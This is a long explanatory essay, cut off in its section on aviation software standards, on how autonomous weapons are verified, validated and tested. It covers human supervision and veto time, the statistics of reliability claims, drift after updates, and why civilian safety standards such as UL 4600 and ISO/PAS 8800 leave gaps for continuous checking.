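# Continuous verification, validation and testing of autonomous weapons: the missing standards and the reliability of human supervision

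## What does it mean to verify, validate and test an autonomous weapon?

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A guided missile may steer itself and detonate its own warhead but still fall outside this definition because a person chose its target.

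Armed forces test autonomous weapons before making them available for operational use. Afterwards, developers update the software, units take the weapons to places with different weather and terrain, and opponents adapt. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) argued in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* that the rules did not cover these changes. They wrote that the commercial sector offers certain guidelines for evaluating systems that learn, but they found no specific standards for continuous verification and validation of autonomous weapons, and so too little assurance that the weapons will be reliable and predictable for their operators. Most of the terms in that claim have technical meanings that differ from everyday use.

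### Verification, validation and two kinds of testing

An imaginary drone interceptor that guards an air base will serve as an example. Its radar and camera detect small flying objects, an image-recognition model classifies them as hostile drones, friendly drones or birds, and a launcher fires at anything the model labels hostile. An operator watches a screen and can veto any shot. The figures given for this weapon here are also invented.

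Verification checks whether a system meets its written specification, such as a requirement that the launcher abort within half a second of a veto. Engineers can sometimes prove such a property mathematically. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) explains that they cannot do so for many complex systems. Engineers then prove the property for a simplified model of the system or run many simulated engagements, so the result depends on how accurately the model or simulation represents the real system.

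Validation checks whether a weapon meets its users' needs. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines it as an assessment against the sponsor's operational need, in the most realistic environment achievable. An interceptor that recognises four-rotor drones in daylight at one kilometre, as its specification requires, passes verification but fails validation if attackers send fixed-wing drones at dusk and it cannot recognise them. The term causes confusion because "validation data" in machine learning are examples that developers hold back from training and use to tune the model. A model can score well on these examples before anyone has validated the weapon.

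Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building the system, mainly to find faults they can fix. The Department of Defense guidebook advises testing each AI component alone and then again inside the complete system. For the interceptor, engineers first run the recognition model on stored images. They then run it on the launcher, with vibration, dust and a lag between camera and radar, because some faults will appear only there.

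Operational testing checks whether the weapon works in the hands of its users under realistic conditions, against someone playing the enemy. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems, directs testers to judge effectiveness, suitability, survivability and, where it applies, lethality. They must use some test data that the developers have never seen, including examples unlike the training data. They also measure whether the user can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm to the mission. The manual leaves out reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and generative AI until test procedures for them mature.

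No amount of testing can cover every situation. A robot on an assembly line also works alone, but its surroundings are so tightly controlled that engineers can predict all its behaviour, so Leahy and colleagues call it automated rather than autonomous. The interceptor's surroundings are not controlled in this way. Ten relevant conditions (light, wind, target speed and so on), with ten values each, give ten billion combinations. Testers can only sample these, and the results support conclusions only about conditions similar to those tested.

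### Who decides to fire

An autonomous weapon can have three modes of human supervision. With a human in the loop, the system proposes a target and the operator must approve it before the system engages. With a human on the loop, the system engages unless the operator stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part in the engagement after activation. The interceptor in the example has a human on the loop, though changing its settings might put it in either of the other modes. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, one system may move among all three. Testers therefore also have to examine the transitions between modes and the cases in which an operator should step in but does not.

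Directive 3000.09 uses different terms. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A weapon whose operator has only a veto counts as autonomous, because it can fire without the operator doing anything. The Department of Defense calls it "operator-supervised" if its design lets operators stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. An operator-supervised interceptor that defends a base is exempt from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need.

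That definition contains a condition about time, and a veto can be nominal if the operator has too little of it. Suppose the model identifies a drone at 1,000 metres, the drone flies at 50 metres a second, and the launcher has to fire before it comes within 600 metres. The operator has eight seconds. If eight drones arrive together, that is one second each. Firlej and Taeihagh illustrate the difficulty with two hypothetical weapons. Weapon A makes the final choice of target and nobody can override it. Weapon B does the same but allows a veto within a very short time. They ask whether a person controls Weapon B at all, especially against an enemy whose own autonomous weapon makes no such pause. Testers cannot answer that from a design document, so they have to put trained operators in front of the screen and measure what they manage to stop.

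### Reliability and predictability

Reliability is the probability that a system performs its function without failure, under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of uses. It falls as the number of uses grows. If the interceptor handles a single engagement correctly 99 times in 100, and failures are independent of one another, the chance that it gets through 50 engagements without an error is 0.99^50, or about 61 per cent. Independence is a generous assumption for software, because one unfamiliar condition can produce the same error repeatedly.

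Predictability is how well a person can foresee what the system will do in a given situation. A system can be predictable without being reliable. An interceptor whose camera is useless in fog fails every time fog comes in, and a crew that knows this will switch to another weapon. A system that is reliable but unpredictable is worse for the operator who can veto its shots. An interceptor might be right in 98 engagements out of 100 but fire at friendly drones in the other two, with no pattern that the crew can see. The operator would not know which two shots to stop. The Department of Defense manual lists a system's accuracy and the user's ability to predict its actions as separate things to evaluate, and it includes the user's ability to predict what the system will do outside its expected range of performance.

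A supervisor therefore learns rather little from a single percentage in a test report. Supervisors need to know where the errors occur, and they need that knowledge to remain accurate after the next update.

### Policy, guidance and standards

Much of the dispute over testing depends on what kind of document one is looking for. A slide from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, divides US test documents into instructions and manuals, which set out what testers must do, and guidebooks, which explain how to do it. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) is in the first group, as a policy that assigns responsibilities and prescribes procedures. The guidebook on autonomous systems is in the second and describes itself as "not a directive".

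Firlej and Taeihagh describe standards as consensus-driven guidelines that a recognised body has approved and that are less constraining than legal rules. The feature that matters for testing their claim is that a standard contains criteria an outsider can use to judge compliance. For the interceptor, a policy might require the programme to retest after any change to the recognition model. Guidance might recommend automated regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check whether the change has broken anything. But an inspector could determine that the new version had failed only with a standard that specified the 5,000 scenarios to rerun, allowed no shots at friendly aircraft, capped the permitted loss in detection, and set a deadline for the tests.

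General standards for verification and validation exist. Leahy and colleagues cite IEEE 1012, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which gives guidance on life-cycle processes, risk assessment and the steps involved for a broad range of systems, software and hardware. So the 2020 claim must concern only criteria for repeating these checks on an autonomous weapon in service.

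The Department of Defense guidebook argues that policy should specify outcomes, decisions and processes rather than particular metrics, because metrics become outdated as technology changes and because people start to aim at whatever is measured (Goodhart's law). As evidence, it cites Directive 3000.09, which was issued in 2012 and needed only minor changes in 2023. The argument is persuasive for policy but less so for technical standards, because a standards body can revise them more often and testers need a threshold to tell a pass from a failure. Standards can still be gamed, since a developer who knows the 5,000 scenarios can train the model on them. Keeping the test data from developers is a partial remedy.

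### The argument of 2020

Firlej and Taeihagh examined what the US government means by human control in weapons and driverless cars. They read the general policies and the more detailed rules beneath them, and found two kinds of control in the weapons documents.

Firlej and Taeihagh describe two kinds of human control over autonomous weapons. "Control by design" means building, testing and reviewing the weapon before any engagement so that it does what commanders intend. The "finger on the button" is a person's ability to stop the weapon during an operation, which they compare to an insurance policy. American officials lean towards control by design and prefer to speak of human "judgment". In a 2018 statement to international talks on autonomous weapons, which Firlej and Taeihagh quote, the US delegation argued that an operator who reflexively approves every strike a machine recommends controls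 each strike but exercises hardly any judgment.

The argument about standards concerns control by design:

1. If people control a weapon mainly through its design, commanders and operators have to be able to trust the result.
2. Trust in a weapon often means reliability and predictability. A person has observed a pattern of behaviour and believes that it will continue, perhaps knowing nothing of the weapon's inner workings.
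3. There must therefore be rules that secure reliability and predictability. The US rules provide for a legal review and for technical evaluation (verification, validation and testing), and the legal review itself depends heavily on the technical results.
4. Existing test practice grew up around systems that people monitor continuously and correct. Software that learns from its own experience changes its behaviour, and nobody can test it exhaustively.
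5. Evaluation would have to continue in service, and for weapons no specific standard governs that. Reliability and predictability towards the operator remain unassured.

The second step is too quick, because trustworthiness involves more than reliability and predictability. The Department of Defense guidebook separates trust, which varies from person to person, from trustworthiness, a property of the system that testers can measure more objectively. In the guidebook, trustworthiness also includes safety, security, the system's ability to report problems it cannot handle, and people's ability to take control when something goes wrong. A standard for reliability and predictability alone would leave out much of this, so the gap, if it exists, is wider than Firlej and Taeihagh described.

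The fourth step depends heavily on weapons learning while in use, which many need not do. If the interceptor's model stays fixed between updates, testers have a stable object to examine, and they need to retest it after known changes and watch for changes in the surroundings. That still requires continuous checking, but the task is more manageable. The conclusion concerns assurance. A programme could test its weapon thoroughly without a standard, and the weapon might be excellent, but outsiders and the operator would have less reason to believe it was.

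Firlej and Taeihagh also found no specific guidelines on when and how an operator with a finger on the button should override the weapon. They add that people often misjudge what machines can do and are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. The operator's veto also weakens when design control fails, because the operator has to foresee what the weapon is about to do in order to stop it in time. If continuous checking lapses and the weapon's behaviour drifts, that becomes harder to foresee.

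### What the evidence can carry

The 2020 article uses only public American documents dated between 2012 and 2018. Firlej and Taeihagh acknowledge that some military rules, such as rules of engagement, are classified and may contain more about the operator's tasks. They also studied only what the rules prescribe, not what test teams or crews do.

They rely on two sources to show that testing is inadequate. The first is a 2013 Pentagon roadmap for unmanned systems. They quote its statement that ranges and facilities had been "adequate to test systems with very limited autonomous capabilities", which implies a shortfall for anything more capable. The second is a 2016 study of autonomy by the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice and does not speak for the department. The board stopped gathering information for the study in August 2015. The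 Fiscal Times' *Pentagon Scientists Worry the US Is Losing the Artificial Intelligence Arms Race* quotes the board's conclusion: "Current testing methods and processes are inadequate for testing software that learns and adapts."

Both passages are about the means of testing, such as ranges, facilities and methods, not about standards. Firlej and Taeihagh themselves say that the 2013 roadmap "articulates standards of testing". They infer that no specific standard for continuous checking existed because they did not find one. That is reasonable for public documents, but it cannot exclude a classified or internal standard. Their claim could also have been right when they made it and wrong now, because they analysed the 2012 version of the directive. Its successor dates from January 2023, the manual on operational testing from December 2024 and the guidebook from September 2025.

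The article's argument holds today only if a weapon that passed its tests can go wrong later in ways those tests could not show. It also assumes that the commercial guidelines offer something that weapons lack, which is doubtful because the article found no detailed federal requirements for verifying driverless cars either. The military rules issued since 2018 would have to demand repeated testing without defining a pass, and weapons programmes would have to have left that gap open in practice. The argument also depends on whether continuous checking is technically feasible, because a standard that nobody can meet is of little use. Experiments and accident records are needed to establish whether operators notice that an update has changed the weapon, and whether people with a veto have managed to use it when a weapon selected the wrong target.

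## Why can testing before fielding not settle how the weapon will behave later?

The 2020 argument depends on the possibility that a weapon can pass its tests and still go wrong in service. If the imaginary drone interceptor has passed and the base commander asks how often it will fire at a friendly drone, the test team can give a statistical answer. That answer holds only while the weapon stays the same and faces conditions similar to those on the test range.

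### What a clean test record supports

Call the interceptor's failure rate p, the fraction of engagements in which it does the wrong thing. If engagements are independent of one another, the chance of n in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Testers who want to rule out a failure rate of p or worse choose n so large that a weapon this bad would have only a small chance, 1 − C, of a clean record. C is the confidence level. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives:

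n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000, the team would need n = 29,956, or about 30,000 engagements without a failure. At this confidence level, n is always close to 3/p, where p is the failure rate, so 300 engagements without a failure are enough to support a claim of 1 in 100. If the team could stage 20 engagements a day, 30,000 would take about four years.

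If the weapon fails once during testing, many more trials are needed to support the claim. A bad weapon can now pass in two ways, with no failures or with exactly one, so the condition becomes (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) = 1 − C, and n rises to about 47,000. Engineers will usually want to repair the fault and start a new count with the repaired weapon. But *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more conservative to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the count and assume that the repair improved nothing. If the failure came at trial 1,000, a new count would require 30,000 more trials without a failure, and the conservative count would require about 46,000.

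Here, 95 per cent confidence means that a weapon with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 or worse would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of producing this record. It does not mean that the weapon has a 95 per cent chance of being good enough.

What the team counts as a trial also matters. The interceptor's camera may take hundreds of pictures of one approaching drone, and if the model misreads the first, it will probably misread the rest. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, therefore count each decision by a car's safety monitor, not each sensor reading, though they note that even successive decisions are only approximately independent. They also show that recording failures without their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use the records cautiously.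 The interceptor's log would have this defect if it did not distinguish missed attackers from shots at friendly drones.

### The road-mileage calculation

The best-known use of this formula is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, on how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The US death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

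That is the easiest case, because it assumes perfect performance. Estimating a fatality rate of this size to within 20 per cent takes about 8.8 billion miles. Showing that the cars are 20 per cent safer than human drivers, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size, takes about 11 billion miles, or some 500 years for the same fleet. Claims about more common events require far less driving. For reported injuries, 3.9 million miles without one are enough, and for reported crashes, 1.6 million.

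Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers of self-driving cars cannot "drive their way to safety". They called for other methods of testing. Because even those methods might not establish before the cars went on sale whether they were safe, Kalra and Paddock also called for pilot studies and for regulation that changes as evidence comes in.

A commander might accept a failure rate for a weapon far higher than one in 92 million, which would reduce the number of trials to something a large programme could attempt. But developers can test cars on ordinary roads, with a safety driver at the wheel, in the same traffic the cars will meet later. Weapons have no peacetime equivalent of that traffic, so testers have to stage the trials and guess what an attack will look like.

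### How use departs from the tests

The formula does not depend on the number of possible situations. If testers could draw 30,000 engagements at random from all those the interceptor will face, a test without failures would limit its average failure rate whether it will face a thousand kinds of situation or ten billion. But a weapon with a low average failure rate could still fail every time in a rare situation. Testers also cannot simply assume that a weapon will work in situations that lie between those they have tested. A launcher that works in light and strong wind will probably work in moderate wind, but a neural network may give the right answer for two similar images and the wrong one for a third that lies between them.

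The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that works for the Pentagon, addressed this problem in a survey for a US–UK meeting. In *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018) wrote that traditional experimental designs cannot statistically assure very low failure rates in systems with extremely large and highly nonlinear sets of possible states. They recommended adversarial testing, in which software searches for the scenarios where the system is most likely to perform badly. This finds faults much faster than random trials, but it does not produce a failure rate because the tests are concentrated on likely failures. Somebody who knows the mission still has to judge how often the bad scenarios will occur. Their example of a tolerable weakness is a fault that appears only in heavy rain below −40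 °C.

But situations that were rare in testing can become common in use. Suppose the interceptor fails once in 20,000 daylight engagements and once in 100 at dusk, and that one test in 200 took place at dusk. Its average failure rate in testing is about 1 in 10,000. If attackers then send three drones in ten at dusk, the rate rises to about 1 in 330. The weapon has not changed and the tests included both conditions, but not in the proportions it now faces. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) describes a vehicle's operating conditions by how often each scenario occurs, because a list of permitted scenarios would miss this kind of change.

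Distribution shift is a difference between the data used in training and testing and the data met in use. It is worse when the new data are unlike anything the model has seen. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, call the rapid loss of performance outside the training data "brittleness", and note that a person might consider the variation that causes it irrelevant. They imagine a weapon trained on many landscapes but field-tested only in temperate Europe. Each round of adjustment after those tests fits the weapon more closely to Europe, and its performance in the tropics may get worse without anyone noticing. The training data can also be flawed from the start. Haugh and colleagues mention image-analysis systems that learned to tell American from Russian equipment by whether the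 picture was brightly lit, though they name no study. Such a system would do well on any test that used pictures from the same collection.

Moving a system from simulation to hardware also changes the conditions it operates in. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, developed a dogfighting program that easily beat a human pilot in a simulator. It no longer performed as well when the agency put it into a real aircraft with a test pilot aboard who could switch it off. *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, who said that many of the novel manoeuvres that had excited the developers were what made the test pilots shut the program down. The simulator had not accounted for a person's tolerance for risk. The human supervisor of a weapon is part of the system,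 so a test without one does not show how the whole system will behave.

Unlike the weather, an enemy will look for the weapon's weak points. A combination of shape, speed and background that would confuse the interceptor by chance once in 100,000 engagements can turn up in every attack after the attackers discover it. The failures are then no longer independent, and the average from the test range is almost useless for predicting the next raid. Haugh and colleagues give the example of physical illusions that repeatedly set off a drone's collision-avoidance routine, a trick that would work less well on a human pilot. An attacker may even try to exploit safety features, by triggering the fail-safe to take the weapon out of the fight. Testers should hire a team to play the enemy, but what that team finds in the time it has sets no upper limit on what a real opponent will find later, with captured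 weapons to study.

Other machines can also make a test result unreliable. Two interceptors on neighbouring hills might each pass their tests alone, then fire at the same drone while a second drone gets through, or one might classify the other's missile as an attacker. The 2012 directive on autonomous weapons already warned against "unanticipated emergent behavior", and Wallin raises the same worry about drones, unmanned boats and command systems from different programmes. The number of combinations to test grows quickly. Five autonomous systems on one base can operate together in 26 different groups of two or more. If each system has an old and a new software version, the full group of five alone has 32 possible mixtures, and testing one mixture supports only limited conclusions about the others.

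### When the weapon itself changes

The p in the formula applies to one version of the weapon. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore requires that tests offered as evidence for a reliability claim be run on the software version the claim covers. Suppose engineers retrain the interceptor's recognition model on pictures taken at dusk. The training adjusts numerical settings that the model also uses by day, so it may improve at dusk but become worse at recognizing birds in sunlight. Engineers cannot work out the new failure rate from the old version's record. Haugh and colleagues point out that any change to a system also risks invalidating mathematical proofs about it, unless engineers apply the proof methods again to the new specification.

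Updates to older military software came in "blocks" every couple of years, which left time for several stages of testing. John Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that AI updates "may be happening in hours and days, not months and years". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he said that without regular updates, especially in a war, the AI will "go stale" and the adversary will corrupt it. He also asked whether qualified people in the fighting units might have to do some of the testing.

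At 20 trials a day, a team with a week between updates could run 140 trials of each version. If all 140 passed, the team could claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate was below about 1 in 47, far short of showing a rate of 1 in 10,000. Leaving the software unchanged would keep the test record applicable, but the record would describe how the weapon performed against the enemy as it was last year. This practical difficulty with a single round of testing arises even if the weapon does not learn by itself.

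Firlej and Taeihagh nevertheless put self-learning near the centre of their case. The 2018 survey makes a similar connection. It lists ten recurring problems in testing autonomous systems, taken from training material that the Department of Defense was preparing:

- seeing inside the machine's reasoning, to find out why it made an error
- tracing success or failure of a mission to particular autonomous behaviours
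- checking whether the system's internal picture of the world is good enough for its task
- settling tactics and operator training early, because they are part of the design
- measuring human trust
- handling higher safety risks, both on the range and in use
- finding vulnerabilities that an enemy can exploit
- anticipating emergent behaviour
- dealing with changes after fielding
- verifying and validating the training data

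The entry on changes after fielding covers systems that keep learning or adapting during operations. Haugh and colleagues say that such systems need periodic regression tests and a way to predict what they might become, whereas traditional testing deals with the system as it is today. The entry does not mention the developer's updates, although they can change a weapon just as much.

It is hard to establish whether weapons now in service learn in this way. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list many deployed military systems with documented unmanned or AI capabilities, including Russia's Lancet and Turkey's Kargu, both loitering munitions (drones that wait over an area and then crash into a target). Their table gives each system's maker, purpose and status, but not whether its model changes in use. They name "adaptivity" and "post-deployment drift" as problems of modern military AI. By adaptivity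 they mean that behaviour shifts in response to new inputs, and by drift that performance declines over time. Neither shows that a system learns in use, because a model whose settings never change can show both. It reacts differently to different images and gets worse as the images become less like its training data.

Shanahan's remarks describe software that goes stale unless someone replaces it, which fits fixed models better than models that learn in use. The Pentagon's manual on operational testing excludes reinforcement learning, but this is only weak evidence for the same conclusion, because developers can use that method in the laboratory and freeze the result before fielding. The public evidence does not rule out a fielded weapon that retrains itself, particularly in a secret programme, but it supports treating replacement by update as the ordinary case and learning in use as a poorly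 documented possibility.

Most of the argument still holds after that correction. With a fixed model there are still too many situations to test, conditions still shift, enemies still search for weak points, autonomous systems still interact, and updates still arrive. But a fixed model does not change unless someone decides to change it, so testers can pool the records of every interceptor that runs the same version. If each interceptor learned from its own engagements, a hundred interceptors would gradually become a hundred different weapons, each with a short record. The drawback of a shared model is that any flaw in it is present in all hundred interceptors at once.

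Firlej and Taeihagh were right that evaluation has to continue after fielding, but they gave a narrower reason than they could have. A rule that applied only to self-learning weapons would miss most of the ways a test result goes out of date.

### Can other evidence replace some of the trials?

The figure of 30,000 is calculated as if the team knew nothing about the weapon except its test record. This is too pessimistic for a weapon that engineers have designed carefully and spent years analysing and simulating. The team can use that other knowledge in three ways.

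Simulation allows many more trials than live testing. By 2020 the driverless-car company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. But a simulated engagement is as informative as a real one only if the simulator reproduces whatever would make the real weapon fail, and an error in the simulator recurs in every run. If the simulated dusk is too clear, all 30,000 runs at dusk share that error. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), Mary Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, draws on experience with driverless cars to argue that real-world testing is essential for uncovering hidden failures and that relying exclusively on simulation for weapons could lead to catastrophic oversights. It is safer to use simulation to choose which live trials to run. The Range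 Adversarial Planning Tool, a prototype that Haugh and colleagues describe, searches a virtual environment for conditions in which the system performs badly or reacts sharply to small changes. Testers then try those conditions with the real system and use the results to correct the simulator.

Bayesian methods start from a belief about the failure rate and revise it as results come in. They give the probability that the weapon is good enough, which is what the commander asked for. The danger is that a favourable starting belief can take the place of test evidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reduces this danger with a conservative version of the method. The assessor only has to state a probability, θ, that the system already meets a strict engineering goal, ε, which lies below the failure rate p that the tests are meant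 to rule out. The method then finds the least favourable complete belief consistent with that statement.

When there have been no failures, the least favourable case is simple. With probability θ the system only just meets the goal, and with probability 1 − θ it only just misses the required rate. After n clean trials the odds in its favour are θ(1 − ε)^n to (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n. Requiring confidence C gives:

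n = ln[C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ)] / ln[(1 − ε) / (1 − p)]

Zhao and colleagues applied this to the RAND example, with the engineering goal of a car a hundred times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is 90 per cent sure beforehand that the car meets this goal needs 69 million clean miles, a quarter of the RAND figure, while one who is 10 per cent sure needs 476 million. The table shows the same calculation for the interceptor, with a required rate of 1 in 10,000 and a goal of 1 in a million.

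| What the assessor believes beforehand | Clean miles for the car, from Zhao and colleagues | Clean engagements for the interceptor |
|---|---|---|
| No prior belief (the standard formula) | 275 million | 30,000 |
| 90% sure that the design meets its goal | 69 million | 7,500 |
| 10% sure that the design meets its goal | 476 million | 52,000 |
| After an update, 99% sure that the new version is no worse | 19 million more | 2,100 more |
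| After an update, 80% sure that the new version is no worse | 170 million more | 19,000 more |

The reduction in testing in the second row depends on the assessor's 90 per cent prior confidence. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a separate safety system that stops the vehicle when the learned software fails and is simple enough for engineers to verify by established methods. The interceptor might have a mechanical or electronic block on firing at anything that transmits a friendly identification code. That would justify some prior confidence that it would not shoot at friendly drones. The block would not protect a civilian aircraft without the code, so for that kind of error the assessor's position may be close to the third row. No number of failure-free trials can establish a failure rate lower than the engineering goal, because the assessor's stated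 belief gives no grounds for claiming one.

The advantage can also reverse when failures occur. In a case with 43 deaths, the conservative method with a 90 per cent prior requires about 79 billion miles, compared with about 5 billion in the RAND analysis.

The last two rows of the table show how much new testing an update requires, assuming that the old version has already completed its 69 million miles, or 7,500 engagements, without a failure. If the assessor were certain that the new version was no worse, the old record would carry over completely and no new trials would be necessary. One per cent of doubt about this requires 19 million miles. With 20 per cent of doubt, the new version needs more testing than the old one did from the start, because the assessor began with a strong belief that the old version met a strict goal but believes only that the new one is probably no worse. More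 miles by the old version will not remove this doubt. Beyond a certain point they increase the requirement, because they make it more likely that the old version was exceptionally good while leaving open the possibility that the new one is not.

It is difficult to say what would justify 99 per cent confidence in a retrained neural network. Engineers can explain why they expect an improvement, and regression tests can support that expectation, but the doubt concerns situations that the engineers have not considered and the tests do not cover.

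Old evidence can also count in part when the system stays fixed and only its surroundings change. In an example by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, a car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, and the share of adverse scenarios falls from 14 to 9 per cent. From this they assume 90 per cent confidence that summer is no worse. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure can then replace about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. A weapon usually moves from easier conditions to harder ones, from the test range to war, which makes it very implausible to assume that the new conditions are no worse.

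All these calculations treat the trials as independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) considers a sceptical assessor who does not accept that assumption. As tests accumulate without a failure, the conservative confidence at first stays close to the usual figure, then grows more slowly, reaches a maximum and finally falls towards zero. A plausible explanation is that a very long run of successes starts to suggest that the tests are too similar to one another. A sceptic would have good reason to suspect this if a test range launched the same few models of target drone from the same hill every morning.

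## Why do commercial safety standards not suffice for autonomous weapons?

Makers of cars, aircraft and medical devices also release software that they cannot test exhaustively and later change. If their standards already explained how to recheck such software in service, weapons programmes could adopt them, and the gap described in Firlej and Taeihagh's study would be small. The main federal document on driverless cars in that study, the Department of Transportation's *AV 3.0* of 2018, was voluntary and left companies to manage safety with a mix of best practice, consensus standards and guidance. Civilian documents have become more specific since then, and several now call for checks after release.

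Older standards concentrate on the period before release. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) found that most existing standards follow a sequence from requirements through design, construction and testing to deployment. That sequence assumes that engineers can write complete requirements before anyone uses the system. The paper called for standards that reach beyond the design stage and allow continuous certification for systems whose functions change in operation.

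### Car standards for faults, blind spots and learned software

ISO 26262, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) whose current edition dates from 2018, deals with faults in vehicle electronics. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) sets out the standard's definitions. Safety is the absence of unreasonable risk, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Harm means physical injury to people, and a hazard is a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. Engineers list the hazards and rate each one by how bad the injury could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how well the driver could still prevent it. Hazards with higher ratings require more rigorous protection. In the imaginary drone interceptor, a cracked cable that freezes the camera picture would be a hazard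 of this kind.

Koopman and Widen write that, in practice, the industry presumes a car is safe once series production starts. A safety defect found later counts as a flaw in development or manufacture and may lead to a recall. ISO is now preparing a third edition of *Road vehicles — Functional safety*. A draft of Part 6, on software, is out for enquiry among ISO's members, while Part 7, which covers operation and service, is at an earlier stage.

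An interceptor can also fire at a heron when every component works correctly. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), addresses this kind of hazard in cars. The cause may be a gap in the specification (developers did not consider herons) or a technical limit (the camera cannot tell a heron from a drone at that distance). Either can go unnoticed until particular circumstances trigger it. Under the standard, developers search for unknown hazardous scenarios and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. One clause covers the operation phase, with topics to observe and a process for evaluating and resolving problems. Koopman and Widen point out that the standard still presumes that developers can write a sufficiently complete specification before deployment.

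The most recent of the three, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024), comes closest to continuous verification. Its clause on operation covers collecting field data, periodically re-evaluating the safety argument, and retraining, revalidating, re-approving and redeploying a model. But ISO concedes in the introduction that detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk are "not possible", because uses of AI vary widely and the technology changes quickly, so each project has to construct its own safety argument. The document is a Publicly Available Specification, which ranks below a full international standard, and ISO marked it for revision in February 2026.

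### UL 4600 and feedback from the field

UL 4600, a standard from the US safety organisation UL, instead requires the developer to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment (*Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, 2023). UL published the first edition in April 2020, two months before a journal accepted Firlej and Taeihagh's article. The third edition added driverless lorries, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

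After release, the standard relies mainly on safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false. Suppose the interceptor's safety case includes the claim that the weapon can tell friendly drones from attackers. With the launcher locked, the crew could log every friendly drone that flies past the base and record the fraction that the model labels hostile. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, that fraction would be an indicator.

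Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, went through the standard clause by clause and found several duties that bear directly on a changing weapon:

- Developers may not rely only on indicators that register accidents after they happen. They also need indicators that give warning, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe.
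- They must tie each measurement to the version of the product that produced it.
- They must reduce the risks of a software update, and consider whether the update makes the old indicators unsuitable.
- They must collect breaches of the thresholds and use them to improve the product.

Ratiu and colleagues also write that, after a breach, a company could make its vehicles drive more slowly, bar them from certain streets, retrain the model or, in an extreme case, ground the fleet.

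Ratiu and colleagues, several of whom work for companies in the Volkswagen group, openly acknowledge the method's weaknesses. An indicator can stay below its threshold while the claim is false, because it measures only part of what the claim covers. For example, the interceptor's log would miss any misidentified drone that the crew never recognised as friendly. A safety case is also too large for every claim to have an indicator, and a warning may come too late for engineers to find the cause. Ratiu and colleagues propose a second layer of monitors to test the first. One of them would raise an alarm whenever a loss occurred without a warning from any lower-level indicator.

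UL 4600 lacks the kind of pass mark a weapons inspector would need. UL states that the standard sets neither pass/fail criteria for safety nor acceptable levels of risk. "We're not standardizing the product," Philip Koopman, whose company helped to develop it, told Mobility Engineering in *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. An assessor can determine whether the developer has covered the required topics and argued the case well, but the developer still sets the thresholds.

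### Aircraft software and general guidance on AI

Aviation has stricter criteria for ordinary software. Regulators in the United States and Europe accept DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011, as a way to show that airborne software meets their rules. It sorts software into five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure would not affect safety. Level A has 71 objectives, each of which an auditor can check. For instance, developers must trace every requirement to code and to a test, and the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. After a modification, engineers analyse what it affects and verify those parts again.

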